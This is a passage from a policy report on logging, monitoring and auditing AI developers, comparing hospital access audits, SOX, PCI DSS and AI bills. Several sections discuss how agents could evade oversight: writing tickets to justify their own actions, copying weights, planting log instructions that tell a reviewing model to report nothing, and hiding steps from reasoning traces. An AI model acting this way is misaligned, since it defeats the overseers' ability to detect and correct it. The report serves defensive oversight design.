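"Explanation-Based Auditing" tested whether a hospital's database could explain why employees opened patients' charts. It used one week of records from the University of Michigan Health System, in which about 12,000 users accessed the charts of 124,000 patients about 4.5 million times. Simple explanations covered 90% of accesses, but mostly because the same employee had opened the same chart before. Appointments, visits and documents explained only about 11% of first accesses, since the database usually named the doctor but not the nurses who worked with that doctor.

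Fabbri and LeFevre filled the gap by grouping employees who tended to open the same patients' charts. One group clearly corresponded to the cancer centre. With these groups, the software explained over 94% of all accesses on the last day of the week. When they added records of laboratory tests, medications and scans, it explained 73% of first accesses.

To check that the software would not simply explain every access, the test included an equal number of fake accesses, each pairing a random employee with a random patient. With suitably sized groups, more than 90% of the explained accesses were real. But people who snoop look up colleagues, neighbours and relatives rather than random patients, and the software would automatically explain a nurse's access to the record of a colleague being treated on her own ward.

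Treating repeat accesses as explained is also risky. In the email trial, 313 of the 326 repeat violations in the unwarned group involved a patient whose chart the employee had already opened. Fabbri and LeFevre's software would have cleared those repeats, even though a reviewer who had caught the first access would have known not to. An earlier access should count as an explanation only if it had a good explanation itself.

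Even if 94% of accesses could be explained, about 270,000 of 4.5 million would remain unexplained, far too many for people to read in a week. Most would probably be innocent. For example, accesses by nurses who set up intravenous lines all over the hospital were among the hardest to explain.

An AI developer could clear internal sessions by matching them with assigned tasks, approved training runs and on-call rosters. In the earlier training-pipeline example, a ticket about crashes would explain why the sub-agent opened the pipeline's settings, but it would not explain copying model weights. The explanation must come from a record that the agent cannot write to, because an agent that can create tickets could write one to justify its own actions.

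Outsiders may also notice patterns that a single organisation cannot. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic flags improper access to Michigan Medicine patient records* reports that Epic, which supplies Michigan Medicine's records software, flagged unusual requests from outside companies. The hospital's review then found possible improper access affecting about 551 patients.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

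Suppose a developer's models handle one million sessions a day, of which ten are of real concern. A detector catches 90% of those ten and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It sounds accurate, but the share of its alerts that are real is very small:

(10 × 0.9) ÷ (10 × 0.9 + 999,990 × 0.001) = 9 ÷ 1,009, or about 0.9%

Reading 1,009 alerts at five minutes each takes about 84 hours, which is more than a full working day for ten people. A reviewer would see about 111 false alarms for every real one and could easily start closing alerts without much thought.

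Making the detector more sensitive would hardly help, because catching all ten cases would add only one real alert to about a thousand others. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 0.01% would leave 109 alerts, which a team could read in about nine hours.

The developer can also narrow the scope or add a second check. For illustration, assume that 20,000 of the million sessions are high-risk internal ones and that they include half of the real cases. Assume also that the second check is slower and more careful, and that it keeps 90% of the real alerts and dismisses 95% of the false ones. These are the daily averages:

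| What the developer reviews | Alerts for people to read | Real cases among them | Real cases missed | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sessions, one check | 1,009 | 9 | 1 | 84 hours |
| High-risk sessions, one check | 24 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 2 hours |
| All sessions, two checks | 58 | 8.1 | 1.9 | 5 hours |
| High-risk sessions, two checks | 5 | 4 | 6 | 25 minutes |

Narrowing the scope saves the most time, but only because the developer stops looking for half of the cases. That may be reasonable if the cases outside the scope are much less dangerous. A second check misses fewer cases, but it may perform worse than in the table. If both checks flag the same unusual but harmless sessions, the second will dismiss far fewer than 95% of the false alarms.

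Published accuracy figures can mislead because many tests contain a far higher share of misconduct than real logs do. Hoang (2026), in *Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection for Cross-Provider Health Data Exchange*, simulated 500 sessions in which hospitals shared patient records, 99 of them suspicious. Simple rules caught all 99, and about 85% of their alerts were correct. That implies about 17 false alarms among the 401 normal sessions, or about 4%. At that rate, a developer with a million sessions a day, ten of them involving real misconduct, would get about 40,000 false alarms a day.

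Tests of anomaly detectors on real audit logs are still rare in health care, according to *Enhancing healthcare information security through VAE-driven anomaly detection in EHR access patterns*. An AI rule should therefore require developers to report a detector's false-alarm rate on their own logs, and a laboratory score alone should not be enough.

### Why AI activity is harder to review

Normal work in a hospital is fairly predictable. A ward nurse opens the charts of patients on the ward, mostly during a shift. AI researchers have no such routine, and some of their assigned work may look just like misuse. A red team, for instance, tries to make a model misbehave to find its weaknesses.

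Developers can reduce the confusion by having testers register their projects in advance. Registration should give reviewers context, but they should still review registered sessions, since a dishonest employee could otherwise pass off misuse as a test. Normal activity also changes with each new model. If a new version works for six hours without stopping and the old one stopped after an hour, software trained on the old pattern may flag almost every session.

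Five minutes may be enough to review a short conversation, but one agent's task can run to thousands of steps. If each of the 58 alerts in the table took an hour, a team would need 58 hours a day instead of five. Reviewers can't safely save time by judging each step on its own, because some steps are suspicious only in combination. For example, an agent might read a password file in step 40, write a harmless-looking script in step 900 and send data out in step 2,100.

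The log therefore has to keep the steps of a session together. jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy*, a summary of an Anthropic study, notes that the company could see individual tool calls in data from its public API but could not reconstruct whole agent sessions. Data from Claude Code, its coding agent, did show whole sessions. The common session identifier proposed earlier would let reviewers follow whole sessions across a developer's internal systems.

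### What developers report

OpenAI and Anthropic have published some figures on how they monitor their own agents. OpenAI ran its monitor for five months over tens of millions of internal coding trajectories, which are records of everything an agent did during a task. According to IT Brief Australia, about 1,000 conversations set off moderate-severity alerts, many because of deliberate red-teaming, and OpenAI passed them to its safety and security teams. None reached the highest severity level, which is meant for behaviour such as coherent scheming.

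Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists several kinds of review: automatic monitoring of Claude Code use after the event, checks on proposed code changes, security monitoring, and what staff notice in ordinary work. According to ai.rud.is' summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a monitor that reads both the request and the response covered roughly half of Anthropic's agents' activity by August, measured in tokens. A second stage removes false alarms and sends about 50 trajectories a week to researchers. Anthropic acknowledges that monitoring does not cover all agent use.

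Both companies' figures average about seven cases a day, although the companies count different things. A small team can handle that many. But the figures alone do not show whether serious misbehaviour is rare, whether the monitors miss much of it, or whether the companies set their thresholds to suit the number of people available.

OpenAI also reports that its monitor flagged every incident that employees had reported independently, and found others. A comment on *How we monitor internal coding agents*, the company's post about the system, questions whether employees' reports are a good test of the monitor. They are probably an easy test, because employees report what they happen to notice. The comparison therefore provides little information about well-hidden misconduct that both employees and the monitor would miss.

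### When the reviewer is another model

At this scale, an AI model will have to do most of the initial log review. It can read thousands of steps in minutes, and it does not tire after repeated false alarms. It can also compare sessions from different teams, which no single manager would normally see. However, it can fail in ways that a human reviewer would not.

The reviewing model may have the same blind spots as the model it reviews, as with agents that review each other's code. A developer could use a different model for the second check, ideally one from a different training run, and should have people read the most serious cases. The reviewer should judge the agent's actions as well as its reasoning trace, since the trace may leave out important details.

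The log may contain an instruction to report nothing unusual, written on a web page or by the agent under review. A person would find this suspicious, but a reviewing model might obey it. The reviewing model should therefore not be able to edit the log, switch off monitoring or close a serious alert by itself.

Software can also stop working without anyone noticing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports an eleven-month lapse. The setting that stopped the filter from blocking conversations had also stopped it from marking them for review, so the absence of alerts suggested that nothing was wrong. Anthropic later had a model scan the stored conversations. Staff read 62 of those it flagged, excluding red-team tests, and found none that gave an attacker practical help. The stored log let the company assess the damage, but serious misuse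 could have gone undiscovered for almost a year.

A daily test could have exposed this fault within a day. The developer would insert a made-up session that ought to raise an alert, then check that the alert reached a person. Larger sets of planted sessions can measure how much the monitor misses. If it flags 90 of 100, it probably catches about 90% of that kind of misconduct. This estimate will be too high if the planted cases are easier to recognise than real ones, so people outside the monitoring team should write them and change them often.

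Reading a random sample of unflagged sessions is a useful addition to planted tests but cannot replace them. If reviewers read 300 such sessions and find nothing wrong, they can be about 95% confident, by a standard statistical rule of thumb, that the true rate of misconduct is below 3 in 300, or 1%. In a million unflagged sessions, that would still allow up to 10,000 with misconduct. Sampling is better at revealing common problems that nobody had told the monitor to look for.

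### What a rule should fix

HIPAA requires companies to review logs "regularly," which gives too much discretion to a company that would rather not look. PCI DSS is a better model because it requires at least daily review for critical systems and a written risk analysis to set the schedule for the rest, but daily review is too slow for an agent that can copy a file in seconds. OpenAI's monitor also checked actions after they happened when the company described it, though a faster version could eventually check them beforehand.

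The table suggests minimum requirements. The times are judgements, since there is little published evidence on how quickly AI incidents develop.

| What to review | How often | First response to a serious alert |
|---|---|---|
| Internal sessions with unreleased models, unfiltered models or high-privilege tools | Software checks every session as it runs; people read a random sample each week | Within one hour |
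| Copying of weights, and access to the logs | Software checks continuously; someone outside the team concerned reads a summary each week | Within one hour |
| Changes to models and safeguards | Software matches each change with its approval every day; people read a sample each month | Within one working day, and before the changed model reaches more users |
| Access rights | Managers confirm them every quarter; accounts close on the day a person leaves | Same day |
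| Metadata on customers' use | Software checks every day; a written risk analysis sets any further review | Within one day |

If nobody responds to an alert about a high-risk session in time, the agent's tools should stop working until someone does. Target did not use its automatic deletion option, perhaps because a wrong deletion could disrupt its shops. Pausing an internal coding agent is much less disruptive. Developers would need an exception for agents that keep essential services running, because stopping them suddenly could cause harm.

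After confirming a person's misconduct, the developer should also look back through that person's other sessions, which the hospital in the chiropractic case failed to do. If an agent was responsible, reviewers should search for the same behaviour in every session that used that model version. Hundreds of copies may be running at once, and if one has found a way around a control, others may have too. Nobody should review their own sessions, and alerts about the monitoring team should go to a different team.

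Finally, the developer should keep a record of each review for at least as long as the logs it covers. PCI DSS assessors can ask for evidence of daily reviews, but a statement that "logs were checked" proves very little. A useful record would contain:

- the logs and the period covered, with the number of sessions checked and the number missed
- the version of the reviewing model and its alert thresholds
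- the results of planted tests since the last review
- for each alert that a person read, who closed it, when, and for what reason

Entries in the review record need not repeat what users or staff wrote, so an outside auditor could read them with less risk to privacy. They would also be much quicker to check than the logs. If the activity log contained 40,000 high-risk sessions for March and the review record covered only 31,000, the auditor would know to ask about the other 9,000. The closing times would also be worth checking, since a person who closed 300 alerts in ten minutes could hardly have read them.

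## Checking compliance and enforcing the rule

HIPAA, PCI DSS and SOX differ in who checks compliance. A federal office enforces HIPAA, mostly after a complaint or a breach. Under PCI DSS, merchants hire their own assessors. Under SOX, executives certify the company's controls, an outside auditor tests them at larger companies, and a public board inspects the auditor. SOX is the best model for AI developers, though it is expensive and the main studies of its effects do not measure the benefit of logs separately. Illinois will require annual audits of large AI developers from 2028, but the auditors may find few logs to test.

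### HIPAA: a small office and a million organisations

HHS's Office for Civil Rights enforces HIPAA against more than one million health care providers, insurers and related organisations. Mitch and colleagues report that its investigative staff shrank by 30% between 2010 and 2023, to just 60 people at one point, while complaints and incidents rose substantially. *The Office for Civil Rights Should Enhance Its HIPAA Audit Program* (HHS Office of Inspector General, 2024) lists 64,592 breach reports for 2022, which would have been more than a thousand for each of 60 investigators.

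In 2009 Congress also told HHS to audit organisations periodically, whether or not anyone had complained. In 2016 and 2017 the office audited 207 organisations by reading documents they sent in. These audits covered only eight of the 180 items in its published protocol, and no organisation faced all eight. Two of the items concerned security (risk analysis and risk management), and the rest privacy notices, patients' access to their records and breach notification. The auditors therefore didn't test the duty to record activity or the duty to review the resulting logs.

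The office found serious problems at more than 70 organisations but opened only three follow-up reviews. It then carried out no audits for years, citing a lack of money. The HHS Office of Inspector General recommended that the office make sure organisations promptly corrected the faults its audits found. The office disagreed, partly because organisations could choose to pay a fine instead, and said it had asked Congress for the power to seek court orders. The inspector general replied that paying a fine does not release an organisation from having to follow the rule.

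An AI law can give its enforcers the power to seek injunctions as well as fines from the start, as the U.S. House of Representatives' FRONTIER Act would do for the Attorney General. Funding is also easier to secure. Under Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), large developers will pay the state part of the cost of administering the law. The FRONTIER Act's fees would cover only the cost of registering developers.

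### PCI DSS: assessors whom the merchant pays

A large merchant hires an assessor from a list approved by the PCI Security Standards Council. Smaller merchants generally assess their own compliance with a questionnaire, and many must also pay an approved company to scan their websites for security flaws every three months. If a merchant falls short, the card companies can fine its bank, which passes the fine on to the merchant under their contract.

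*Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (Rahaman, Wang and Yao, 2020) tested how strict the scanning companies were. The researchers built an online shop with 35 security flaws that they could switch on and off, and had six scanning services check it. None fully followed the Council's guidelines, and some certified the shop while it still had serious flaws. The researchers then scanned 1,203 real shopping sites and found that 86% had at least one violation that should have disqualified them from certification.

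Both the scanning company and the merchant have a reason to want a pass, since a merchant that fails can switch to another scanning company. But these scans examine a website from outside and cannot detect whether the merchant logs its employees' access to card data. The study is therefore evidence about paid certification, but provides little evidence about how well merchants keep logs.

Even a careful assessment describes a company only at the time it is carried out. Verizon's payment-security reports put the share of organisations in full compliance at 55.4% in 2016, 27.9% in 2019 and 43.4% in 2020. These figures are low partly because an organisation that misses one requirement counts the same as one that misses fifty. They also suggest that many companies pass an assessment and then let some controls lapse.

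A common objection to detailed rules is that companies learn to tick boxes. A security expert interviewed by Mitch and colleagues said that organisations may assume they are secure once they have completed the prescribed steps. Looser wording gives companies discretion, which they can use to spend too little. A better approach for AI logs is to keep the list of events fixed but test whether the log works. A year of consistent entries from several separate systems is harder to produce for an auditor than a policy document, which a developer can prepare in an afternoon.

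### SOX: signatures, auditors and inspectors of auditors

Under SOX, a chief executive or finance chief who wilfully certifies a false report personally faces up to 20 years in prison and a $5 million fine. But convictions are hard to win. Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, the first chief executive to stand trial under this provision, was acquitted in 2005, although five of the company's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to fraud charges. The signing requirement may have more effect inside the company, because executives who have to sign often ask the managers below them to certify their own areas first.

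The company pays its outside auditor, as a merchant pays its assessor, but SOX limits the resulting conflict of interest. Independent directors choose the auditor, and the auditor may not sell the company most kinds of consulting. The PCAOB inspects the largest audit firms every year and others at least every three years. In its 2024 inspections, it found that auditors had not gathered enough evidence to support their opinion in 39% of the audits it reviewed, down from 46% a year earlier. The PCAOB picks riskier audits to review, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. Without such inspections, outsiders would rarely learn about a weak audit unless the company later collapsed.

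The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, reported in 2025 that larger companies pay more to comply with SOX, but that smaller companies bear a heavier burden relative to their size. Most companies with less than $75 million in publicly held shares are exempt from the outside audit of controls, as are many with less than $100 million in revenue. When companies lost this exemption, their audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%.

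Studies of smaller companies differ on whether the outside audit is worth the money. Ge, Koester and McVay (2017) estimated that companies exempt from the audit saved $388 million in audit fees between 2007 and 2014. But exempt companies that failed to fix weak controls lost an estimated $719 million in earnings, and undisclosed weaknesses delayed a $935 million fall in market value. Iliev (2010) compared companies just above and just below an earlier size threshold. Companies that had to comply with section 404 reported their earnings more cautiously, but the requirement reduced their market value overall.

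None of these figures isolates the effect of logging. The extra $219,000 pays for an audit of all controls over financial reporting, including many that don't involve computers, such as counting inventory. The estimated benefits also come from the whole set of controls. These studies therefore support outside testing of controls in general, and an AI law that required only logs would not necessarily bring the same benefits.

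$219,000 would be about 0.04% of revenue for a developer at Illinois's $500 million revenue threshold. An AI audit could cost several times as much, because auditors have no settled methods for it, and still be affordable. Companies below the threshold could certify their own compliance, but someone should check a sample of these companies. The Defense Department once let contractors certify their own cybersecurity, and Mitch and colleagues report that audits in 2019 found that some lacked basic protections such as two-step login.

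Opponents of SOX also warned that companies would leave American stock exchanges. Piotroski and Srinivasan (2008) found that large foreign companies chose between New York and London's main market much as they had before SOX, while small ones became less likely to list in the United States. Frontier developers are more like the large companies, because few of them would give up American customers to avoid keeping a log. But a rule that applied only to work done in the United States would encourage them to move training runs abroad. The rule should therefore cover every frontier model of any company that sells in the United States, wherever the company trains or uses the model.

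### The audits in Illinois and in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act contains two kinds of outside check. Large developers would hire an auditor each year, much as in Illinois. Very large developers would also hire a licensed "independent verification organization" (below, a "verifier").

| | SOX audit of controls | Illinois SB 315 audit | FRONTIER Act audit | FRONTIER Act verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
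| Companies covered | Larger listed companies | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | "Large" developers | "Very large" developers |
| Question to answer | Do the controls over financial reporting work? | Does the developer comply with the duties on safety frameworks and related reports? | Does the developer follow its own framework? | Are the framework and safeguards adequate? |
| Frequency | Yearly | Yearly, from 2028 | Yearly | At least every six months |
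| Access | Whatever the auditor needs for an opinion | "All materials reasonably necessary" | Materials, records, staff and systems | The same, with nothing redacted |
| Who supervises the checker | PCAOB | No dedicated body | No dedicated body | Under Secretary of Commerce, who can revoke its licence |

In Illinois, the auditor must describe any material departures from the Act and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out that the Act does not define "internal controls". An auditor with a background in SOX would probably include controls over access and changes. But the Act's only example is the appointment of senior staff with enough authority, so another auditor might check little beyond those appointments.

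The auditor's right to necessary materials would cover any relevant logs the developer has. A framework has to describe how the company protects unreleased weights and manages the risks of internal use, so the auditor could reasonably ask for weight-access logs, records of internal sessions and any alerts those sessions triggered. The FRONTIER Act's auditor could also question staff and examine the systems directly.

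Developers worry that audits will expose their secrets. Both laws let them restrict what the annual auditor copies or removes, and even whether it takes notes. Restrictions on copying make sense for model weights and reasoning traces, but a ban on notes would go too far because the auditor could not later show how it reached its conclusions. A developer could instead provide a locked archive on its premises, to which only the auditor could add papers. The regulator could then inspect the papers there.

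In Illinois, the fine for skipping the audit is at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. For a developer with $500 million in revenue, $1 million is only 0.2% of that revenue. A developer can also be fined for breaking its own framework, but not for a bad audit report alone. The FRONTIER Act has the same $1 million maximum but counts each day as a new violation, so a very large developer that refused its verifier access for 30 days could owe $30 million.

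A verifier could lose its licence if a model it had assessed turned out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended adequate corrections that the developer failed to make. This gives verifiers a good reason to report problems. But the bill shields them from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophic harm, whereas investors can sue accounting firms. The shield may be needed to attract any verifiers, but it makes the government's supervision of them more important.

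The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment to reproduce a verifier's findings, similar to the PCAOB's inspections of audits. This would work best if the developer still had the records that the first verifier used. The duty to hire a verifier would begin only a year after the government had licensed one that could take on a client, so it would never begin if nobody qualified.

### Testing a control without a log

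Suppose a developer's framework promises that two people will approve every copy of model weights sent outside its approved servers. An auditor who reads the policy, interviews the approvers and watches them handle one request would learn that the control exists and that the staff understand it. To find out whether the control worked in March, the auditor also needs the copying system's own list of every copy made that month, as a SOX auditor samples from the live system's list of changes.

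Neither SB 315 nor the FRONTIER Act requires the developer to keep such a list. Without it, an honest auditor would have to report the result as what Nian and colleagues call "undecidable". Under the PCAOB's standard, an auditor who cannot do the necessary work must withdraw or decline to give an opinion. The FRONTIER Act would require verifiers to describe any material limits on the information available to them. In Illinois, the report has to describe only the nature of the information the auditor reviewed, so readers might have to notice for themselves that it included no logs.

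Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, argues that oversight under the FRONTIER Act will begin too late without independent verification and records made as events happen. Experience with SOX partly addresses this concern, because companies kept logs when auditors demanded them, even without a direct legal duty to do so. AI auditors might gradually lead developers to do the same.

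I doubt this would happen quickly. A SOX auditor works to a detailed standard, faces inspection by the PCAOB and gives an opinion that investors read. The Illinois auditor has only "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which hardly exist yet for frontier AI. Companies may also see a risk in keeping more evidence. The law firm Cooley warns clients that an audit report could become a roadmap for regulators and advises them to consider the role of legal privilege. But it also recommends keeping consistent records of model evaluations and incidents. Requiring developers directly to log the events in the earlier schedule would avoid years of argument about what auditors may expect.

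### How much access an auditor needs

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors cannot learn enough by sending a model questions and reading its answers. They also need to examine the model's inner workings and "outside-the-box" information, such as training methods, data and the company's own test results. Activity logs are also outside-the-box information.

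An auditor of logs needs direct read access to the log server and a few other systems, such as the chip scheduler, so that the developer cannot filter what the auditor sees. The auditor usually does not need the model's weights or most of the text in the logs, and should read whole sessions only when an entry looks wrong. The objection that an audit would expose secrets is therefore weaker for an audit of logs than for an audit of the model itself.

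### Internal auditors at AI companies

An outside auditor who visits once a year will miss a great deal, so many listed companies also employ internal auditors, who test controls throughout the year and report to the board. In 2002, WorldCom's internal audit team, led by Cynthia Cooper, uncovered false bookkeeping that the outside auditor, Arthur Andersen, had missed. The team found it after one member gained access to the full accounting system and traced individual entries.

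The 2025 proposal for internal audit at frontier AI companies compares staffing the function with employees, an outside firm or a mixture. Employees know the systems and can handle secrets with less risk, but they are less independent because the company can promote or dismiss them. An outside firm is more independent but needs longer to understand the systems. A mixture seems best for logs. Employees could run routine monthly tests, and outside specialists could examine matters in which senior managers have a personal stake.

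Internal auditors should report to the board, not to the head of research, whose teams create most of the log entries. Their work could also reduce the cost of the annual audit, since SOX auditors may rely on some tests by competent and objective internal auditors. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues suggest in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that developers consider a trial audit before the requirement takes effect. A company that ran a trial in 2027 would learn which logs it lacked while it still had time to start keeping them.

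### Oversight of a handful of companies

Mitch and colleagues outline three compliance regimes for the security of advanced AI, and a fourth option that relies on voluntary cooperation. Their ratings are based on judgement because there was too little public data on how secure companies are under existing regimes to show which approach works best.

| Option | Who must comply | How someone checks | Expected level of security | Burden on industry |
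|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government standards | Developers above a computing threshold | Government inspections, audits and simulated attacks | High | High |
| Approval for federal use | Developers that sell to federal agencies | Outside assessor and regular scans | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | Developers that join | Outside assessor and regular scans | Medium-low | Low |
| Voluntary cooperation | Nobody | No formal check | Low | Low |

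Under the government option, a developer of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would face regular audits and simulated attacks by government experts. Inspectors would walk through the training process and compare it with the company's written plan. Developers of models trained with fewer than 10²³ operations would only have to register them, meet basic standards and certify their own compliance. A logging duty would fit easily into this design because inspectors could use the logs to check what had happened between visits.

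Federal policy is currently closest to voluntary cooperation. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that AI executives signed an accord on frontier model safety with President Trump on 29 September. That month, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills.

The small number of frontier developers removes the main weakness of HIPAA's enforcement. HHS can examine only a tiny fraction of a million organisations, so a hospital with poor logs may never be caught. Representative Scott Franklin, a cosponsor of the FRONTIER Act, told Ripon Advance that the bill focuses on a "handful of companies". Sixty investigators in teams of six could visit each of ten developers every year. They could also get to know each company's systems, which would help them notice answers that did not make sense.

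Having so few AI developers also makes it harder to keep auditors and inspectors independent. An auditor with three possible clients could lose much of its business by offending one of them, whereas a large accounting firm has hundreds. A regulator could reduce this problem by assigning auditors to developers and changing them every few years. Inspectors may also hope to work for the companies they inspect, since few other employers need the same skills. A waiting period before they could join a developer would help.

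With so few developers, a regulator could also run the most sensitive tests itself instead of using a private auditor. Its staff could compare the log's latest fingerprint with the witness's copy, or ask without notice for a particular week's entries. These checks take little time, and a surprise request is much harder to prepare for than an annual visit.

### A checklist for auditors

In the most useful single test, the auditor chooses a model that customers are using and calculates a fingerprint of its weights on a live server. The fingerprint should match that of the checkpoint named in a promotion entry. The auditor then follows the log back through each training run to the data, code and reward signals that went into it. Each change that required approval should have an entry by someone authorized to give it, dated before the model reached its users. The auditor repeats these checks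 for the current system prompt and safety filters.

Software can check the names and dates for every change. People should then read a random sample of the approvals to see whether the reasons make sense. If they read 60 and find no fault, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all the approvals are faulty.

This test can miss a training run that was never logged, so other tests have to start from outside the log. The auditor, rather than the developer, should choose the samples and dates for all of these tests.

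| Test | What the auditor does | What a failure could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Trace a released model | Follow every change in it back to an approval | Someone changed the model without permission |
| Find missing runs | Compare chip schedules and cloud bills with logged training runs | Staff or agents trained a model outside the log |
| Check for rewriting | Recalculate the chain of fingerprints and compare it with the witness's copies | Someone altered or deleted entries |
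| Attempt a forbidden act | Have a tester try to open an unreleased model without permission, then look for the entry and all its fields | The system does not log failed attempts |
| Identify the person behind an agent | Pick an edit by a sub-agent and follow the session identifiers back to whoever started the work | Shared accounts hide responsibility |
| Look for former staff | Compare the list of departures with open accounts and recent sessions | Accounts stay open after people leave |
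| Plant a suspicious session | Insert a made-up case and time the response | Monitoring is off, or nobody reads the alerts |
| Check reasoning traces | Compare stored traces from high-risk sessions with their fingerprints | Traces are missing or altered |
| Restore an old record | Ask for a checkpoint and log entries from near the end of their retention period, and run the checkpoint | The company keeps files it can no longer use |
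| Check privacy | Pick several occasions when staff read users' text, review the reasons, and look for text kept past its deletion date | Staff browse private conversations, or the company keeps them too long |
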